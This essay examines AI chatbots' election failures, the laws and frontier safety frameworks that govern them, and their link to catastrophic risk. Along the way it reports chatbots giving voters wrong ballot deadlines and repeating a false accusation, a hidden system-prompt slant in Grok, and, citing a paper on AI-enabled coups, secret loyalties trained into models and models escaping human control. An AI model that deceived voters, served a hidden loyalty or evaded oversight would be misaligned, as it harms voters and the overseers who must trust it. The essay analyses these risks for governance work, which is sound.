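No US federal law requires a chatbot to give correct information about voting. More than half the states have laws on deepfakes in campaigns, and most require a label or ban deceptive material in the weeks before an election. These laws mainly apply to the people who make or distribute the material, and courts have struck some down.

California passed two laws on deceptive election content in 2024. One restricted its distribution, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the laws in court, as did X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down both. He found that the first violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that the second conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms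 from liability for what their users post.

The first ruling limits what states can do about fake adverts, but it does not decide whether a state could require a company to correct a wrong deadline given by its chatbot. Section 230 may not protect the company, because its own product wrote the answer, but courts have yet to settle this.

Regulators can act quickly when an existing law fits. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the ban on robocalls with artificial voices covered AI-generated voices. The agency took about eight months to issue its $6 million fine. In Romania, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act 23 days after the first round of voting. Both responses came too late to help the affected voters and could only deter future offenders. A company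 can change its product in hours, so its response time matters much more before polling day.

### Harms that no rule covers

None of these laws covers an unintentional error by a general-purpose chatbot. When Gemini gave the wrong Pennsylvania deadline, it produced no deepfake or paid advert, and Google did not intend it to influence the vote. Deliberately sending voters a false date may be a crime, but a company whose product does so by mistake is probably not committing one, even though the harm to a voter who believes the date is the same.

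Talarico could in theory sue over a false accusation that a chatbot repeated. But US law requires a public figure to prove that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and it is uncertain how a court would apply that test to software. It is even harder to challenge in court an answer that leaves out a candidate, or a slant that an owner introduces through a hidden system prompt.

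### Scoring an incident's severity

Regulators with limited staff would need to decide which failures to pursue first. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes an Incident Severity Score for this purpose. In its basic form, a committee rates an incident from 0 to 1 on four factors: impact (how much it harms democracy), exploitability (how easily someone could use it maliciously), replicability (how widely it could be repeated) and exposure (how many people it reaches). The committee also gives each factor a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

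The linear version is a weighted average:

S = *w*ᵢ*I* + *w*ₑ*E* + *w*ᵣ*R* + *w*ₓ*X*

A multiplicative version is meant for factors that make each other worse:

S = 1 − (1 − *I*)^*w*ᵢ × (1 − *E*)^*w*ₑ × (1 − *R*)^*w*ᵣ × (1 − *X*)^*w*ₓ

As an illustration, suppose a committee rates Grok's false deadlines and the Talarico answers. The false deadlines score high on replicability because Grok could repeat the error to anyone who asked, and low on exploitability because no attacker was involved. The Talarico answers score low on exposure because that measure counts people who received the false answer from a chatbot, and nobody outside the companies knows how many did.

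| Factor | Grok, 2024 | Talarico, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Exploitability | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Replicability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Exposure | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, Grok's linear score is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.55. The next table adds two other sets of weights. One gives 0.5 to exposure and 0.1 to exploitability, and the other swaps those two weights. Both give 0.2 each to impact and replicability.

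| Weights | Grok, linear | Talarico, linear | Grok, multiplicative | Talarico, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Half on exposure | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Half on exploitability | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

With equal weights, the two incidents score almost the same. A committee most concerned with the number of people reached would pursue the Grok incident first, while one more worried about foreign attackers would pursue the Talarico case. Sahoo and Chhawacharia would let regulators demand design changes when a score exceeds 0.6 and suspend a product when it exceeds 0.8. On the same facts, Grok's score can fall above or below 0.6, depending on the weights. With equal weights, switching from the linear to the multiplicative formula raises both incidents' scores above 0.6.

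The multiplicative version also has a serious flaw. If any factor with a positive weight is rated 1, the whole score becomes 1. A trivial mistake with no impact would therefore receive the maximum severity score if everyone saw it.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that the weights are political and argue that debating them openly is better than hiding them in a supposedly neutral assessment. They also want a high score to start a public discussion rather than trigger an automatic penalty. If groups cannot agree, the most protective assessment from the affected communities would prevail. This is a fair defence of using weights, but the resulting score reflects a committee's priorities more than it measures harm.

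The full model is further from practical use. It combines seven categories of risk, including electoral manipulation and surveillance, and estimates how each pair interacts, which requires 36 parameters. The researchers plan to validate it on three groups of past cases but have not yet done so. The trigger for intervention is also flawed because, as written, it depends on the share of past incidents that scored above a threshold, so a new incident's own score does not determine whether to intervene.

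None of the four basic factors measures how the company responded. Grok would have received the same score even if xAI had fixed the error in an hour, unless the committee lowered its exposure rating. The score would be more useful for judging governance failures if it included how long the company took to correct the error and whether the error recurred, because these are the parts of an incident that a company controls after the first report.

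### The free-speech objection

Critics argue that stricter duties would make the government a judge of political truth. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements do not lose constitutional protection just because they are false. An official who could fine companies for inaccurate political answers could use that power against answers the official disliked. This danger is plausible because, as Bernard notes, AI companies already face accusations from the right that their models are biased against conservatives.

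Companies might also respond by making their chatbots refuse to answer. Leading chatbots declined 31 percent of NewsGuard's questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later, when they repeated falsehoods about twice as often. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard believes the earlier refusals created an illusion of safety but "left users in the dark". A law that punished every error could lead companies to bring those refusals back.

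Checking facts about voting procedure is different from judging political opinions. Pennsylvania, for example, publishes a single deadline for requesting a mail ballot, and an official can check an answer against it without deciding whether a tax plan is fair or a candidate is honest. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

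But the Court was referring to intentional deception, and a chatbot can give a wrong answer without anyone intending to deceive. A duty to correct an error after notice would be easier to defend than a penalty for the error itself. For example, a state election office could report a wrong deadline, and the company would have 48 hours to correct it or replace the answer with a link to the official page. Refusing to answer without providing the link would not satisfy the rule. Grok's ten-day delay would clearly have breached such a rule if an election office had reported the claim on the first day.

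The rule would not cover the Talarico accusation. Someone would have had to decide whether the accusation was true, and the critics most fear giving the government that power during a campaign. Public reporting of correction times would be a safer way to pressure companies in such cases.

Even voting procedures can be disputed, because courts sometimes change the rules weeks before an election and an official page may be out of date or, as Norden fears, deliberately false. The law would need to let a company challenge a notice in court and, until the court rules, show voters the official answer with a note that it is disputed.

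## The link to the governance of catastrophic risks

The largest AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such frameworks. The frameworks deal mainly with risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Only some cover election failures, because companies and legislators disagree about what counts as a catastrophe.

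### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its list of misuse risks, which also includes cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A model reaches the threshold for this risk, which the company calls a critical capability level, if its interactions with people can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts". It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

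Before the first public release of a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations" to measure how close the model is to each threshold. A spokesperson told Axios that the tests for manipulation include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), and Google DeepMind (2026) presents its experiments on efficacy and propensity as part of the same effort. A worrying result triggers an alert before the model reaches the threshold. The company then analyses the risk and plans safeguards, such as monitoring or closing accounts. If the model has reached the threshold, the company must also write a safety case (an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable), and an internal body must approve it before release.

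The definition doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, so it is unclear whether an election is one. It also gives no figures for "substantially" or "severe", so if an experiment shows that a model changes people's minds, the company still has to decide whether the change is substantial. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change a great deal.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, kept the definition. It slightly raised the recommended protection against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, adding defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The company advises against costlier protection because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

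Version 3.1 also introduced a lower threshold, the tracked capability level, for harm that would be significant but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes it as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. The new levels apply to weapons of mass destruction and to models that might escape human control, but not to manipulation. Neither threshold would probably cover a model that could swing a close Senate race, since the harm would be significant but few people would call it as severe as a chemical attack.

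Another provision allows Google DeepMind to consider what other companies' models can already do when it judges whether a release is acceptable. This matters more for persuasion than for most risks, because models from several companies are now more persuasive than expert humans. Each company could reasonably conclude that its own release adds little risk, even if all the releases together add a lot. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but criticises it for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

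### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the framework's description of the highest risk level for persuasion, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025. The company explained that persuasion does not fit the framework, which covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to three other safeguards: the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave; limits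 on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The company did not explain whether persuasion meets each one, but the criteria can be applied to election manipulation.

| Criterion | AI manipulation of an election |
|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | A path to a changed result is easy to describe, but the path from there to thousands of deaths is long |
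| Measurable | Partly: experiments measure changes in opinion, but seldom votes |
| Severe | Usually not, by OpenAI's definition |
| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Partly: propaganda is old, but cheap individual conversations with millions of voters are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not: courts can annul a result and voters can vote again, unless the winner ends free elections |

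OpenAI's decision was consistent with the criteria, but its other reason for the decision is weaker. Mowshowitz objects that society's need to act does not excuse a company from acting, and OpenAI's own treatment of biological weapons supports him. OpenAI tracks them closely under the framework, even though the framework also recommends better public preparation for pandemics.

Safety experts were divided over the new version, according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" on testing modified models. Others criticised the removal of persuasion.

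OpenAI still studies some forms of deception. One of the framework's research categories covers a model that can carry out a long cyberattack by itself, including tricking people into helping when necessary. The framework therefore covers persuasion when it is a step towards a cyberattack, but not when it is used to influence voters.

OpenAI covers the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with California and EU rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with election interference as an example. It sets three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

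That preference makes sense because an influence operation often shows up as a pattern across many accounts, which no test of a model can reveal before release. But monitoring starts only once people can misuse the product, and outsiders cannot see how well it works. The Iran-linked operation had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI reported it. The company may have detected it much earlier, but voters had no way to know.

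OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, five days before the US midterms. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new principles include honesty and helping users make their own decisions, but the company acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect them. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. That revision gives the company an opportunity to reconsider where persuasion belongs.

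### Different definitions of catastrophe

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage human control, and the automation of research. None concerns persuasion or elections, which Anthropic leaves to its usage policy and its research on social effects. In 2025, Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither set a threshold for political manipulation, although xAI's Grok has the best-documented history of changes to its political answers.

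California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.

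The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers a wider range of harms. Developers can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, whether or not the harm includes deaths or damaged property. It describes this risk as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and notes that the ability to do so could undermine democratic processes.

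| Document | Harm it covers | Manipulation of an election |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Not covered by itself |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Listed, with no tiers |
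| Anthropic | Harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Harm "at severe scale" | Covered if it counts as a high-stakes context and the harm is severe |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Listed as an example of what manipulation could undermine |

Suppose a foreign government uses a model to deceive two million voters and its preferred candidate wins. Nobody is killed and no property is damaged, so this is not a catastrophe under SB 53. The law also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which would be hard to show because the harm would come from millions of separate conversations. The same campaign is close to a central example of the risks the EU Code covers.

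The Code calls for signatories to define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to set none for manipulation. It also doesn't bind every developer, because Meta refused to sign it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter contains the duty to assess manipulation.

### One ability with many uses

The most direct argument for including elections in these frameworks has three premises:

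1. A model that is good at manipulating voters has a general ability to change people's minds.
2. Someone could use that ability to cause much larger harm, for example by talking an engineer into opening a secure system or turning a population against a vaccine during an epidemic.
3. Developers should track any ability that could cause such harm before it becomes dangerous.

The third premise describes what frameworks are for. The second is plausible, since criminals already obtain passwords by deceiving employees. The first is doubtful, because the models that changed the most opinions did not get the most petition signatures, and Google DeepMind's model was less effective on health than on finance. A developer that tested persuasion only on voters might therefore learn little about how well its model could deceive an engineer or a patient.

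Critics also point out that the measured effects are small. Most of the shift in opinion fades within months, and even the most persuasive model in the American test changed the position of fewer than one person in five, far from "almost anyone". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, and that people use AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely.

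That report appeared in February, before the comparison in which models beat elite debaters, so its statement about persuasiveness is already too cautious. The effects also seem to be growing, since newer models changed more minds about in-state tuition than an older one did eight months earlier. A threshold is supposed to be in place before a model reaches it, so a small effect today is a reason to set a high threshold rather than no threshold.

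Models may not keep getting more persuasive. If they beat debaters mainly by supplying more information, their persuasiveness may level off well before it becomes dangerous, because people can read only so much in a conversation. But the experiments lasted minutes, so they cannot rule out a larger effect from a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year.

Developers' published results also don't show whether a model has reached a capability threshold for persuasion. Anthropic's simulated influence operations measure how often Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, refuses to help, but the threshold depends on how persuasive the model would be if a user got past the refusals.

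The argument therefore supports measuring manipulation in several settings, including elections. It does not show that any current model has reached a catastrophic level.

### Elections choose the regulators

Legislators and presidents decide how strictly to regulate advanced AI. If AI failures change who wins an election, or leave the winner with too little authority to impose costly rules, governments may control dangerous systems less well, which would make a catastrophe more likely. On this view, protecting elections is part of protecting people from AI, even if chatbots never help anyone build a weapon.

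The argument is right that elections affect how AI is regulated. AI companies' executives and investors spent more than $100 million on the 2026 midterms because they expected the winners to write the rules. The argument is less convincing when it assumes that AI failures in elections will usually favour weaker control. Random errors, such as a wrong ballot deadline or an invented scandal, could hurt a candidate who favours strict rules as easily as one who opposes them. There would be a reason to expect failures to favour weaker control if a company secretly slanted its chatbot against candidates who wanted to regulate it.

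Any estimate of how much AI failures in elections add to catastrophic risk depends on guesses. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that these failures change who wins a national election, and that the wrong winner would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The failures then add 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, to the risk. This would be worth preventing if the catastrophe could kill millions, but nobody has measured either of the two assumed numbers. If the wrong winner is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, the expected effect is zero.

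The more serious problem is that the same argument would apply to gerrymandering, campaign donations and failing local newspapers, which also affect who governs AI but which no one would put in a developer's safety framework. OpenAI defends its high bar for severe harm by arguing that the worst risks should receive attention in proportion to their size. A safety team that must also investigate slanted summaries has less time to check whether a model can design a pathogen.

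This drawback is real but easy to exaggerate. Google DeepMind already assesses manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and the people who run persuasion experiments are rarely the ones who test knowledge of virology. Still, the objection is largely right. Election officials, legislators and developers have good reason to take election failures seriously because elections determine who the regulators are, but this is weak grounds for calling those failures catastrophic.

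### Using AI to seize or keep power

A small group that wants to take over a country has always needed many soldiers and officials to carry out its orders, and they can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

They identify three sources of danger. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system during training, so that it seems to serve everyone but acts for one person at a decisive moment. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

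Elections matter to this argument because they decide who starts with lawful command of the army and the civil service. An elected leader who wants to stay in power illegally has less to seize than an outsider. Citizens would normally remove that leader at the next election, so the leader would have to cancel it, rig it or persuade enough voters to win it.

Persuasion is only one of these options, and a group with an obedient automated army would not need it. Most of the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe would remain even if no model could change anyone's vote, so the argument gives limited support to a threshold for persuasive chatbots.

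Secret loyalties are a stronger link between election failures and catastrophic risks. A chatbot with hidden instructions to favour its owner's candidate has a milder form of this fault, since it serves someone else's interests without the user's knowledge. Users could find Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump because it was written in the system prompt, but a loyalty instilled through training would be much harder to detect.

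The same controls would help against both faults. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, every developer should be able to show that no insider, not even the chief executive, could use its systems to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require monitoring, restricted access and limits on who can change a model. A company with such controls could also require two people to approve any change to its chatbot's political answers, and it could keep a permanent record of who approved each one.

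Thresholds on political persuasion, by contrast, could help incumbents stay in power, because a government that can block a model for being too persuasive could block models that persuade voters to remove it. This is a particular problem because the person most likely to seize power may already be in office. A test could reduce the danger by using equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing positions and applying the same limit to all of them. But officials would still have to decide whether a frightening argument about immigration or climate change is manipulation or a fair warning.

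A limit on persuasiveness would also make models less useful to people who use them honestly. In one experiment, ChatGPT persuaded about a third of participants to give up mistaken economic beliefs, and a less persuasive model would presumably have changed fewer minds.

These objections are enough to reject a cap on how persuasive a political answer may be. They don't apply to rules about who may secretly change a model, because an auditor can enforce those rules without judging any political opinion. The argument for these rules therefore still holds, and it is the best reason to treat some election failures and some catastrophic risks as one problem.

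### Elections as a rehearsal

Most catastrophic AI risks have never occurred, so it is hard to know whether a developer's procedures would work. Elections let developers practice, because they take place on known dates and anyone can check the answers to questions about how to vote. A company can use an election to show that it can find errors before the vote, correct them quickly and explain what happened. If it can't do this for an election, the public has reason to doubt what it says about harder problems.

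The weak point in the comparison is that elections are an easier case than catastrophic risks. Pennsylvania publishes its election deadlines, so a model's answer can be checked against them, but no official page lists everything a model might reveal about making a pathogen. A wrong deadline also harms voters a few at a time, which lets a company learn from the first complaints. With a weapon capable of killing thousands, the first incident may be the catastrophe. Finally, most voters want a correct answer, while an attacker keeps trying new ways around the safeguards.

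Success and failure are not equally informative, however. Suppose that 90 percent of companies with reliable safety procedures handle an election well, and so do 60 percent of companies with unreliable ones, because the task is fairly easy. Someone who starts out thinking a company is as likely to be reliable as not should raise that estimate only to 60 percent if it does well:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

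If the company does badly, the estimate should fall to 20 percent:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.20

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a test is easy enough for most companies to pass. A company could fail the election tests because it had assigned its best people to biological weapons safeguards. Its poor results should then lower confidence in those safeguards by less than this calculation suggests.

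Some election tasks are similar enough to tasks in managing catastrophic risks that even success at them is informative. OpenAI has an incident plan that runs from detecting a problem to finding its cause and reporting it where the law requires. The company could follow the same steps for a serious election error and publish the timeline so that outsiders can see where it lost time. Elections are also the most natural test of its claim that monitoring after release is the best protection against manipulation. With OpenAI's consent, an independent team could run small mock influence operations with no real audience and record how many the company caught and how soon.

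Such a rehearsal would test how quickly a company responds, how honestly it reports and whether its departments work together, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether a model could help build a weapon. The argument holds within those limits, and it does not depend on treating a wrong election deadline as a catastrophe.

### A lower threshold for manipulation

A framework could use tracked capability levels like Google DeepMind's to cover election risks without treating them like those from weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model could reach a tracked level for manipulation if it changes significantly more minds than a professional canvasser, partly by making false claims.

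A developer whose model reached this level could still release it, but would have to publish the size of the effect, how long it lasted and what share of the model's claims were false. The developer would also have to watch more closely for mass political messaging in the months before a major election. Because these duties would be limited to measurement, disclosure and monitoring, they would give a government little power over which arguments a model may produce. They would also cost far less than the safeguards for dangerous biology. Several of the 2026 models that outperformed canvassers might already have reached the level, which would make it useful now.

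A manipulation threshold would not catch the most common election failures. Developers built these frameworks to require more protection as a model becomes more capable, but chatbots usually give wrong deadlines because they fail to search, rely on an outdated page or misinterpret a new rule. A less capable model is likely to make more of these mistakes, and a capability threshold would not catch them.
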